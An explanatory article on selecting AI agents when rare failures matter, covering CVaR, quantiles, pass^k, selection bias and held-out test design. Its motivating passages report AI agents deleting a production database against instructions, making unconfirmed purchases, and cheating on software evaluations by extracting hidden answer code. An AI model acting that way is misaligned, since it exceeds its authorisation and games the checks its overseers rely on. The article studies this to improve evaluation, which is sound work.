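# Choosing Among AI Agents When Rare Failures Matter Most: Tail Risk on Held-Out Scenarios

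## Why average reward misleads when failures are rare

Selecting an AI agent under tail risk means choosing which of several finished systems to deploy when a rare failure would do more harm than a better average would do good. The "tail" is the set of rare outcomes that are worst. An AI agent here is any program that takes a series of actions to get something done, such as a controller for a walking robot, a driver in a car simulator, a rule for reordering stock, or a language model that edits files through software tools. Developers usually have several agents to choose from, because they train a system several times, save copies along the way and try different prompts.

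People usually choose an AI agent by testing every candidate on a set of tasks and taking the one with the best average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes average task success as the dominant way to evaluate agents and lists some failures that followed. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's confirmation. Internal assessments had rated both agents capable. Two incidents are not enough to estimate a failure rate, but they show the kind of event that an average success rate does not capture.

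### The decision

The evaluator starts with a finite set of candidate policies. Each candidate is a complete, frozen agent, including its prompts, tools and settings. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a preprint, treats an agent as a model together with its tools and its harness, the code that orchestrates the two. Under that definition, changing the harness creates a new candidate to test. Candidates can also be snapshots of one system. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared 50 versions of a simulated humanoid, saved at even intervals during training. Reliability did not rise steadily from one version to the next, so simply taking the last one would have been a poor way to choose.

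A scenario is one task or set of starting conditions on which a candidate is tested. Scenarios come from a distribution, which sets how often each kind appears, ideally as often as it will in deployment. A run is one complete execution of a candidate on a scenario, and its return is its total score, where larger is better. Two runs on the same scenario can end differently because language models generate text partly at random and events in the world also involve chance.

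A failure is an outcome that the evaluator has defined in advance as unacceptable. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car failed when it hit a wall, and a humanoid failed when its head dropped below 0.7 metres. Defining failure takes more thought for language-model agents, because a plain success rate counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file as the same miss. It is still worth doing beforehand, because an evaluator who has seen the results can choose a definition that favours a particular agent.

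The failure probability is the chance that a run ends in failure, averaged over the scenarios and over the randomness within a run. Two agents with the same failure probability of 0.5% can therefore behave quite differently. One might fail on average once in 200 attempts at every scenario, while the other might fail every time on one scenario in 200 and never on the rest.

The evaluator also needs held-out scenarios, meaning ones that nobody used to train, tune or choose the agent being tested. A developer who adjusts a prompt until the agent passes a list of tasks doesn't yet know how well it will do on other tasks.

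The number of runs is also small. Robot trials are especially hard to run in large numbers because people have to supervise them. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute and Princeton University, gives 10 or 50 trials as typical of what is feasible, and the preprint *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) still described general-purpose robot policies as limited to a small number of runs on hardware. Language models don't need this supervision, but a single run of a multi-step workflow takes several model calls. The evaluation budget often limits how well anyone can measure rare severe failures in such workflows, according to the preprint *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026).

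The evaluator has a handful of frozen candidate agents, a supply of scenarios, and a limited number of runs. They can choose one agent to deploy, or none.

### Policy A and policy B

Take two invented candidates. Policy A returns 100 in 99.5% of its runs and −2,000 in the other 0.5%. Policy B is duller: it returns 85 in 99.95% of its runs and −2,000 in the other 0.05%. The −2,000 outcome is the failure. Their true averages are:

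- A: 0.995 × 100 + 0.005 × (−2,000) = 99.5 − 10 = 89.5
- B: 0.9995 × 85 + 0.0005 × (−2,000) ≈ 84.96 − 1 = 83.96

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return in an ordinary run | 100 | 85 |
| Return in a failed run | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Failure probability | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Average return | 89.5 | 83.96 |
| Expected failures in 10,000 runs | 50 | 5 |
| Chance of no failure in 200 runs | 37% | 90% |

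Anyone who ranks the agents by average reward picks A over B, even though A fails ten times as often. Over 10,000 runs, A earns about 55,000 more reward than B, even after deducting the penalties for failures, but it also fails 45 more times.

Choosing A would be sensible if −2,000 captured the full harm of a failure and the operator could withstand 50 of them. But B would have the higher average if the penalty for a failure were larger than about 3,230, roughly 60% more than assumed. Few people could estimate the harm of a wiped customer database or an injured pedestrian precisely enough to know whether it exceeds that threshold. An average lets enough good runs offset any failure, and the number of runs needed depends on a penalty that somebody had to make up.

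Engineers in older safety-critical fields mostly don't let good routine performance offset rare catastrophes. Rabanser and colleagues point to the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An airline can't make up for missing that target by landing more flights on time. For the same reason, their overall reliability score for agents averages several properties, such as whether an agent gives the same result twice, but leaves out safety violations. They argue that averaging these in would make it harder to spot an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

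A buyer who ranks agents by average cost can end up choosing the one with the worse tail. In a preprint, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) evaluated agents that five standard algorithms had trained to cross a simulated space without touching hazards. Each violation added to a run's cost, so lower is better, and each run had a budget of 25. On one task, CPO's average cost was 19, which is under budget, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher average cost of 47, but its worst tenth averaged only 110.

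These figures are uncertain because they average over only three trained agents per algorithm, and Tetteh and Fleming ran each agent 100 times, so "the worst tenth" means ten runs. CPO also had a low return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for the better algorithms. But Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the same pattern with an example that anyone can check by hand. An agent with zero cost in 90 runs and a cost of 100 in the other 10 has an average cost of 10, which is well within the budget, although one run in ten has a cost four times the budget.

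### What a short test leaves out

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows the true averages, but in practice they have to be estimated from a test. Suppose each candidate gets 200 runs, each on a fresh scenario. The chance that A never fails is 0.995^200, or 37%. If that happens, A's measured average is 100, and the results give no sign that a failure scores −2,000. The chance of seeing no failures rises to 78% with 50 runs, which is about the most a robotics laboratory might manage, and to 95% with 10 runs.

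Counting failures instead of averaging returns does not solve this problem. In about a third of 200-run tests, neither A nor B fails, so their counts tie. In another 3 or 4%, B fails and A does not, so A looks safer even though it is the more dangerous policy.

Raising the penalty for a failure can make the true average better reflect how bad the operator thinks a failure is. If the penalty rises from −2,000 to −5,000, A's true average drops to 74.5 and B's only to about 82.5, so B is now the better candidate by the operator's own measure. But a test in which A never fails still gives A an average of 100, whatever the penalty, and about 40% of 200-run tests would still rank A first. A heavier penalty also makes the true average depend more on runs that the test probably does not contain.

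Uesato and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car. Suppose a company decides that one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Then any car with a failure probability above one in 100 million per mile has a negative expected return, and the company would do better not to use it. The average return is the right criterion here, but the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that it is positive.

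The same thing happened with a real set of candidates, the 50 versions of their humanoid. When they tested these on randomly drawn starting poses, 36 had not fallen once after 500,000 runs, more than it had taken to train the agent, so the test could not rank those 36. The experiment dates from 2018 and today's agents are far more capable, but that does not solve the problem, because the better an agent is, the longer a random test takes to find a failure.

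Choosing the candidate with the highest score makes the problem worse because it favors luck as well as merit, an error known as selection bias. Suppose ten candidates all behave exactly like A. Each has a 37% chance of a clean 200-run test, so the chance that at least one has a clean test is about 99%. If one does, the winner scores 100 and goes into service with an advertised average 10.5 points above its true average and an advertised failure rate of zero. Adding more candidates makes this more likely.

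### Where the ideas come from

*Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) traces the problem of picking the best of several noisy options to a question the statistician Edward Paulson raised in 1949. Researchers could already test whether several grains gave the same yield, or several drugs the same benefit, but when they found a difference they also wanted to know which was best. Robert Bechhofer and Shanti Gupta developed procedures for this in the 1950s, and as computing became less expensive from the 1990s on, the work moved from fields and clinics into simulation. Some of these procedures fix the confidence the evaluator wants and try to reach it with few samples. Others fix the number of samples and try to allocate them well, which is closer to the position of someone with 200 runs. In this literature, "best" has usually meant the highest average. The review covers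 only that case and mentions selection by quantiles or proportions as related problems.

Methods for studying rare failures developed in other fields. *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling* (Andral, 2022) finds the basic technique in papers that Herman Kahn and Gerald Goertzel wrote in June 1949 about radiation passing through thick shields. They sampled more heavily in the regions that contributed most to the answer, then reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Structural engineers face the same difficulty when they estimate how likely a bridge is to fail in an earthquake or an aircraft in turbulence. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) defines rare events as those with a probability below roughly one in a thousand, where plain random simulation becomes very inefficient. Policy B's failure probability is already below that threshold. Uesato and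 colleagues drew on this literature when they looked for a faster way to test their humanoid.

Ways of scoring the tail came from finance. Banks had long reported value at risk, a loss that they expect to exceed only with some small stated probability. In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to build portfolios around the average of the losses beyond that point, known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. After the heavy trading losses of 2008, the Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, announced a switch from value at risk to the same measure, under the name expected shortfall. The Committee's *The market risk framework in brief* (2019) explains that value at risk did poorly at capturing extreme losses. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, then borrowed the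 measure. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) proposed computing CVaR over repeated runs of a single fixed policy, and reported that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. The practice has spread slowly. Seven years later, Tetteh and Fleming wrote that standard evaluations of safe reinforcement learning still report the average cost and omit how that cost is distributed across runs.

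## Ways to measure the worst outcomes

An evaluator who distrusts the average needs another measure to rank candidates by. Several exist, and they can give different rankings even for A and B. Those two policies are hypothetical, so an evaluator can compute each measure exactly. For a real candidate, the evaluator has to estimate it from test runs, and the estimate gets worse as failures get rarer.

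### Failure probability

The simplest measure is the failure probability, p. An evaluator estimates it by dividing the number of failed runs by the total. The failure probability is 0.5% for A and 0.05% for B, so B ranks first. People outside the project can understand this number and compare it with limits they already use, such as a tolerable number of accidents per year.

The failure probability counts every failure the same. If A's failures scored −2,000,000 instead of −2,000, p would still be 0.5%. An evaluator can partly fix this by sorting failures into severity grades beforehand and reporting a probability for each grade. The failure probability also leaves out useful work, so an agent that declines every task may get a p of 0.

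### The lower quantile

The lower quantile depends on a tail level, α, which is the fraction of worst runs that the evaluator wants to look at. If R is the return of a run, then the quantile is:

- q(α) = the smallest return x for which P(R ≤ x) ≥ α

In other words, at least a fraction α of runs return q(α) or less. This is what banks call value at risk.

At α = 1%, A's quantile is 100, its second-lowest return, because only 0.5% of its runs return −2,000. B's quantile is 85 for the same reason. Neither quantile shows that the policy can fail, and ranking by them favors A, as ranking by the average did.

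A smaller α can put B ahead, but only within a range. At 0.1%, A's quantile is −2,000 and B's is still 85, while at 0.05% both are −2,000. The quantile favors B only when α is above 0.05% and no higher than 0.5%. Those bounds are the two policies' failure probabilities, so an evaluator who knew the range would already know both probabilities.

Even inside that range, the quantile does not reflect how bad the outcomes below it are. If a fifth of A's failures, or 0.1% of its runs, returned −1,000,000 instead of −2,000, the 0.2% quantile would still be −2,000.

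### Conditional value at risk

CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. Imagine lining up 10,000 runs of A from worst to best and taking the first 100. Fifty of them are failures and fifty are ordinary runs. B's first 100 contain five failures and 95 ordinary runs. The worst-1% CVaR of each is therefore:

- A: 0.5 × (−2,000) + 0.5 × 100 = −950
- B: 0.05 × (−2,000) + 0.95 × 85 = −19.25

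B is now far ahead, and it stays ahead whatever the penalty for a failure, whereas the average favoured B only once the penalty passed about 3,230. A scores 15 points more in ordinary runs, but nearly all of those runs lie outside the worst 1%. The size of the gap still depends on the penalty. Adding 1,000 to the penalty lowers A's average by 5 and its CVaR by 500.

The general definition, which Bourigault and colleagues use, averages the quantiles up to α:

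- CVaR(α) = (1/α) × the integral of q(u) for u from 0 to α

Papers often give a shorter definition of CVaR, the average of all returns at or below the α quantile. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* defines it this way. The two definitions agree when returns vary smoothly, but they differ when many runs share the same return. A's 1% quantile is 100, and every run of A returns 100 or less, so the shorter formula averages all of A's runs and gives 89.5. It gives 83.96 for B. An evaluator who coded this formula literally would report the plain average as CVaR and choose A. The safe method is to sort the runs and average only as many of the lowest as the tail should contain, even if that means including only some of the runs tied at the cutoff.

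Ties like these are normal in testing because any finite set of runs gives a discrete distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) extended CVaR to such distributions in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* and noted that they are common in models built on scenarios and finite samples.

#### The Rockafellar–Uryasev form

There is a second way to compute CVaR that does not require finding the quantile first. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, a preprint, write it for returns, where larger is better:

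- CVaR(α) = the maximum over η of [ η − (1/α) × E(max(η − R, 0)) ]

Here η is a trial threshold and E means the average over runs. A run's shortfall is how far it falls below η, or zero if it doesn't. The formula divides the average shortfall by α and subtracts the result from η. Its value is the highest number this gives across all choices of η.

For A at α = 1%, a threshold of η = 0 gives 0 − 100 × (0.005 × 2,000) = −1,000. A threshold of 100 gives 100 − 100 × (0.005 × 2,100) = −950. At 200, every run scores below the threshold, and the result drops to −10,850. The maximum is −950, at η = 100. This threshold is also A's 1% quantile, so one search gives both the maximum and the quantile.

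Bourigault and colleagues work through an example in which a run returns 0 with probability 4%, 0.5 with probability 8%, and 1 otherwise. The worst 10% of runs contains all the zeros and enough of the 0.5s to fill the remaining 6%, so it averages 0.3. With the threshold at 0.5, the average shortfall is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, and the formula gives 0.5 − 0.02/0.1, which is also 0.3.

The form is most useful for improving CVaR, not just measuring it, because it turns a problem about sorted runs into one about averages, which standard optimisation methods can handle. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev used it to find a portfolio and its value at risk in one calculation. Liu and colleagues use it to train language models, with a small network that learns the threshold for each prompt.

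#### Coherence

CVaR is also coherent, meaning it meets four conditions that financial theorists set for a sensible measure of risk. Adding a fixed amount to every return raises the measure by that amount. Doubling every return doubles it. A candidate that does at least as well as another in every circumstance never gets a lower value. And the value for two sources of return combined is never lower than the sum of their separate values.

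The quantile can violate the last condition. Suppose an operator runs three independent copies of A and adds up their returns. Each copy fails less than 1% of the time and has a 1% quantile of 100, so the operator might expect the total to have a 1% quantile of 300. But the chance that at least one copy fails is about 1.5%, so the 1% quantile of the total is −1,800. CVaR does not have this problem. The three separate CVaRs add up to −2,850, and the CVaR of the total is better, at about −1,816.

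### The worst observed run

The worst outcome seen in testing is a simple measure, but a poor one for comparing agents, because it depends on how long each agent was tested. It is more useful for diagnosis, since an engineer can open the log of that run and find out what went wrong. It also proves that the agent is capable of a particular failure, such as deleting a database.

If a policy fails with probability p on each run, the probability that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 runs, that is 0.7% for A and 61% for B. The table shows how the expected worst return changes as the test gets longer, even though the policies stay the same.

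| Number of runs | Chance that A has no failure | A's worst return, on average | Chance that B has no failure | B's worst return, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | −3 | 99.5% | 75 |
| 200 | 37% | −1,229 | 90% | −113 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | −1,986 | 61% | −736 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | −2,000 | 0.7% | −1,986 |

With enough runs, both policies end up at −2,000 and the comparison is useless. Unequal testing is worse, because it can penalise a policy for being tested more. Suppose a team gives A 50 runs and then, because B looks promising, gives B 1,000. There is a 31% chance that B fails at least once while A never does, and a 13% chance of the reverse.

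Evaluators may not notice when their CVaR estimate is the same as the worst observed result. This happens when they estimate CVaR for the worst 1% of outcomes from 100 runs, because 1% of 100 runs is a single run.

### Success in every one of k runs

Developers of language-model agents often use pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a user played by another language model, and the same task can unfold differently each time. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can check several answers and keep the one that works, but an agent that issues refunds can't make several attempts and keep only the best.

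If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is:

- pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, so the ratio is the fraction of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from PayPal, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%.

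Agarwal and colleagues read this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row are well served. That reading is too strong, because an estimate from a single test can be far from the true chance. An agent whose true success rate is 80% has a 17% chance of eight successes in a row. The estimator averages 17% over many repeated tests, but a single test gives 100% for ten successes, 20% for nine, and zero for seven or fewer.

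The same coarseness affects their results. They ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each combination of task and simulated personality. When the task was to check whether a customer could have a refund, the success rate ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 across personalities, while pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. The lower values correspond to two failures in 16 runs and the higher values to one, so a single run accounts for the whole spread. Two other tasks had a perfect pass^8, but Policy A would also get a perfect score in 92% of 16-run tests.

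If every attempt succeeds independently with the same chance s, then pass^k is s^k. For A and B, pass^8 is 96.1% and 99.6%, and pass^1000 is 0.7% and 61%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so pass^k can be far from s^k. In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded about 61% of the time. At that rate s^8 is about 2%, but its pass^8 was about 25%, probably because it could do some of the tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), a preprint, tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks with three repeats and also found systematic departures from s^k.

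So pass^k measures consistency within a task, which is not quite the same as safety. Suppose one version of A fails once in 200 runs on every scenario, and another always fails on one scenario in 200. With k = 200, pass^k is 37% for the first and 99.5% for the second. But over 200 fresh scenarios, both have the same 37% chance of avoiding failure. To measure that chance, an evaluator has to use sequences of fresh scenarios, rather than repeats of one scenario, and count how many the agent completes without a failure.

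Like the failure probability, pass^k treats all failures alike. Estimating it directly also requires at least k runs per task, so a 200-run test is too small for pass^1000.

### When CVaR ranks candidates as the mean does

CVaR looks like a different criterion from the average, but sometimes it is the average on another scale. Let M be the highest return that a candidate can get, and suppose that runs below M are rarer than α. Then the worst fraction α contains every run that fell short of M, topped up with some perfect ones. All the other runs, a fraction 1 − α, return exactly M. So:

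- mean = α × CVaR(α) + (1 − α) × M

Rearranging this gives a result that Bourigault and colleagues prove:

- CVaR(α) = (mean − (1 − α) × M) / α

For A at 1%, this gives (89.5 − 99) / 0.01 = −950, as before. If two candidates have the same M, the right-hand side differs only in the mean, so CVaR ranks them in the same order as the mean. The worst-1% CVaR reversed the order of A and B only because their best returns differ (100 for A and 85 for B).

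A third invented candidate, Policy C, returns 100 when it succeeds, as A does. It succeeds more often than A, in 99.95% of its runs, but its failures score −15,000.

| Tail level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | CVaR of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 89.5 | 83.96 | 92.45 |
| 10% | −5 | 74.6 | 24.5 |
| 1% | −950 | −19.25 | −655 |
| 0.1% | −2,000 | −957.5 | −7,450 |
| 0.01% | −2,000 | −2,000 | −15,000 |

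C ranks above A on the mean, the 10% CVaR and the 1% CVaR. These three measures must rank the two agents the same way because A and C share a maximum of 100 and both fall short of it in fewer than 1% of runs. An evaluator who reports the 1% CVaR alongside the mean therefore adds no further evidence in C's favour. Only the 0.1% CVaR ranks C below A, because C's failure is far worse.

In the extreme case of pass-or-fail scoring, where a success scores 1 and a failure 0, Bourigault and colleagues show that CVaR equals 1 − p/α when the failure probability p is below α, and zero otherwise. With α at 10%, agents that fail 2% and 5% of the time score 0.8 and 0.5, so CVaR ranks them in the same order as their failure rates. Agents that fail 12% and 40% of the time both score zero. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, CVaR therefore provides no information beyond the failure probability, and it can hide differences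 between agents.

How often this happens depends on the task. Bourigault and colleagues tested workflows where language models repeatedly review an answer, and compared each step's effect on the CVaR with its effect on the mean. On questions about financial reports, where some models' errors were rare, the median difference was zero. On a set of multiple-choice questions with more frequent failures, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.33 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. A walking robot scored on distance covered is even further from the special case, since almost every run falls a little short of the best one.

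#### Choosing the tail level

If α is well above the rate at which candidates fall short of a shared maximum, CVaR ranks them the same way the mean does. If α is below every candidate's failure probability, CVaR measures only how bad the failures are, not how often they happen. That is why A and B tie in the last row of the table, although A fails ten times as often. The informative values of α lie between these extremes, and an evaluator can't know exactly where in advance.

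The evaluator can reasonably fix α before testing, as with the definition of failure. They could choose several levels, perhaps 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and report CVaR at each along with the failure probability. Translating α into a number of runs also helps. For an operator who expects 10,000 runs a year, the worst 1% is 100 runs and the worst 0.01% is the single worst run.

The choice of α also depends on the stakes. Liu and colleagues doubt that one level suits every application. They would use a small α for uses like medical advice, where rare harm may be unacceptable, and a larger one for casual conversation or creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less useful. A smaller α makes the estimate less precise because fewer test runs fall in the tail. Choosing α does not determine how much average return to give up for a better tail.

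### Which runs go into the tail

CVaR averages the worst members of a collection, so the evaluator has to decide what goes into the collection. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* distinguishes two kinds of variation. Training the same algorithm several times produces policies of varying quality, and CVaR over their final scores describes the worst training runs. Running one trained policy repeatedly also produces different returns, and CVaR over those returns describes that policy's worst attempts.

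A developer who plans to retrain an agent every month should worry about the worst training runs, because next month's may be one of them. Someone choosing among frozen candidates doesn't have this worry, because they can reject a candidate that came from a bad training run. Pooling test results across training runs can hide the differences between the policies they produced. Suppose 24 of 25 trained policies never fail and the other fails in a quarter of its test runs. If each policy has the same number of test runs, the pooled failure rate is 1%, although no policy fails at that rate.

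In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) studied agents that defend simulated computer networks. They trained agents 25 times in each setting to measure how much the results varied between training runs. They then ran the final policies for 1,000 episodes to examine the worst 5% separately. They write that earlier work in their field had reported only the mean return and its variance.

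In training their language model, Liu and colleagues compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. That makes sense if the aim is to remove bad answers to every prompt, but averaging CVaR across scenarios in the same way would mislead someone selecting an agent. The version of A that always fails on one scenario in 200 has a CVaR of 100 on 199 scenarios and −2,000 on the other, and these average 89.5, the plain mean. The version with scattered failures has a CVaR of −950 on every scenario. Pooling all the runs before sorting them gives −950 for both versions, which is right for an operator who will meet scenarios in the same proportions as in the pooled runs.

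### How the definition of failure changes the result

All these measures depend on each run having a label or score, and an automatic check can miss what matters. In τ-bench, a run succeeds if the shop's database ends up in the correct state and the agent has given the user the right information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it broke the shop's rules by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. An evaluator worried about unauthorised purchases would have to check for them separately.

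A reward can also miss a failure that is repaired before the reward is calculated. The simulators that Bates and colleagues used calculate the reward at the end of each step, so if an attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. The researchers instead counted the most machines compromised at any one time during the step. In one example, this count was three, while the usual count was two.

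Two reasonable checks can also give conflicting results. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, a language-model judge failed the agent for its handling of an impatient user who wanted a list of recent transactions. When the researchers reran the same combination of user and task 16 times and checked only whether the agent had completed the task, it succeeded every time.

The choice of label can change a headline result by more than a factor of 20. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

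METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. The test suite had few long tasks to begin with, as only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

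A time horizon describes what a model can do half the time, so it isn't a tail measure. Tail measures depend on far fewer runs, so relabelling a handful can change them greatly. Suppose that 0.5% of A's runs earn their 100 points by tampering with the test. If the evaluator counts those runs as failures, with the same penalty, A's failure probability doubles to 1% and its worst-1% CVaR falls from −950 to −2,000. If the evaluator discards those runs, both figures barely change.

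## Building held-out scenarios

A candidate agent's measured tail risk depends on which scenarios it is tested on and whether its developers have already seen them. Statisticians call a test on held-out scenarios an out-of-sample test.

The evaluator divides the scenarios into a selection split and a certification split before the first run. Developers can use the selection split as often as they like to compare candidates and pick one. The certification split stays closed until they have picked. By then they should also have frozen the candidate, the scoring rule and the definition of failure.

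*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Scale AI, follows this order for agents that work under human supervision. It tests 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent states its confidence in its answer, and answers below a threshold go to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, with 72.8% and 72.5% of answers correct. But to meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review for 29.6%.

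The threshold is deployed with the agent, so it is part of the candidate, and choosing it is a kind of tuning. Chatrath and colleagues choose the threshold on one group of cases, freeze it, and check it on another. If it misses the target there, any adjusted threshold has to be checked on a new set of cases.

### How scenarios leak

The most familiar leak is through training. If a developer publishes test scenarios on the web, the next model may train on them. Removing exact copies from the training data doesn't fully solve this, because a scenario with the same trap but different names reveals nearly as much.

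Scenarios can also leak through tuning. Suppose a developer tests the version of Policy A that always fails on one scenario in 200. The developer runs it on 1,000 scenarios, finds five failures, and adds a line to the prompt to fix each one. The agent now has a perfect record on those 1,000 scenarios, but if each line helps only with its own scenario, the failure probability on fresh scenarios is still about 0.5%.

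Evaluators can cause leaks without changing the agent. They might loosen the scoring rule after reading the results, or discard a scenario as broken after their preferred agent fails it. Some scenarios really are broken, so it helps to write the exclusion rule in advance and apply it to every candidate.

An agent can also find leaked answers during a run. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and some solutions have leaked. In a correction to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a better detector had flagged three more unintended solutions in its single-agent test. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent test, the detector flagged 11 problems. When Anthropic reran them with the leaks removed, the system still solved eight.

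A change of 0.24 points is trivial for an average score, but it is about half of Policy A's failure probability, so a leak of that size could hide about half of A's failures.

### What counts as one piece of evidence

A thousand test results can provide much less evidence than a thousand independent results would. Suppose an evaluator cuts each run of a walking robot into ten-second windows, with a new window starting every second. A single fall then appears in ten windows, so the evaluator should count whole runs instead.

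Runs can also depend on each other. Suppose an evaluator tests a support agent on 1,000 cases, 20 from each of 50 customers. One customer in 200 has an unusual account that makes the agent fail every time, and the agent never fails for the others. Its failure probability is 0.5%, the same as A's. If all 1,000 cases came from different customers, the chance of seeing no failure would be 0.7%. With 50 customers it is 0.995^50, or 78%, because a customer's 20 cases either all fail or all pass, so they count as only one test of this failure.

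Chatrath and colleagues say that the sampling unit should match what the claim is meant to generalise to. If the agent will serve new customers, the unit is the customer; in other work it might be the patient or the site. They also keep repeated runs of one case together, because rerunning a case doesn't make it a new one.

All cases from the same unit, such as a customer, have to go in the same split. If a customer's cases are divided between the selection and certification splits, a developer who tunes on the selection split has partly tuned on the certification split.

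Resampling is a common way to estimate uncertainty. The evaluator draws a new set of results from the old one, with repeats allowed, recomputes the measure, and does this thousands of times to see how much it varies. The evaluator should draw whole customers rather than single cases, because drawing single cases would treat 20 cases from one customer as unrelated and make the result look more certain than it is. Resampling doesn't help when a test has no failures, because every redraw has none either.

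### Many scenarios or many repeats

With 1,000 runs to spend, an evaluator could try 1,000 scenarios once each, or 100 scenarios ten times each. The choice depends on where the variation comes from. Let p_i be the chance that the candidate fails on scenario i. Then:

- B, the between-scenario variance, is the variance of p_i across scenarios
- W, the within-scenario variance, is the average of p_i × (1 − p_i)

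B and W add up to p × (1 − p), where p is the overall failure probability. If the evaluator draws n scenarios at random and runs each k times, then:

- variance of the estimated failure probability = B/n + W/(n × k)

Repeating runs of the same scenario shrinks only the second term, while adding scenarios shrinks both. So for a fixed total number of runs, running each scenario once estimates p at least as well as any other plan.

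How much better it is depends on the agent. The table shows three versions of A, all with a failure probability of 0.5%. The last three columns give the standard error in percentage points, which is roughly how far the estimate typically is from the true value.

| Where A fails | B | W | 1,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 100 scenarios, 10 runs each | 20 scenarios, 50 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
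| On every scenario, 0.5% of the time | 0 | 0.004975 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| On 5% of scenarios, 10% of the time | 0.000475 | 0.0045 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| On 0.5% of scenarios, every time | 0.004975 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 1.58 |

Nobody knows beforehand which row a real agent belongs to, and breadth is the safe choice in all three.

Repeated runs become worthwhile when a scenario is expensive to build, for example because an engineer has to set up a working copy of a company's database. If building a scenario costs c times as much as one run, the best number of runs per scenario is about √(c × W/B). For the middle row with c = 10, that is about ten runs. Repeats are also the only way to find out which scenarios an agent handles unreliably.

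*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues for testing each prompt in depth. Its method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, is modeled on how engineers stress hardware until it fails. It sends a language model the same prompt many times and counts the unsafe answers. Broadwater tested four models on about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each risk category.

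Broadwater first ran a conventional test, with three runs per prompt at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's word choices least random. About 14% of the answers were failures, but 82% of the prompt–model pairs had none. Broadwater then ran each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Some prompts that had looked safe now failed occasionally, and the failure rates of models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate became stable only after 20 to 50 runs.

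Deeper testing should find such prompts, because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row and less than a 1% chance of passing 100. Testing each prompt three times underestimates how many prompts can fail at all, but it gives the right average failure rate over many repeated tests. Broadwater's conclusion that shallow tests systematically underestimate risk therefore doesn't follow for the average failure rate.

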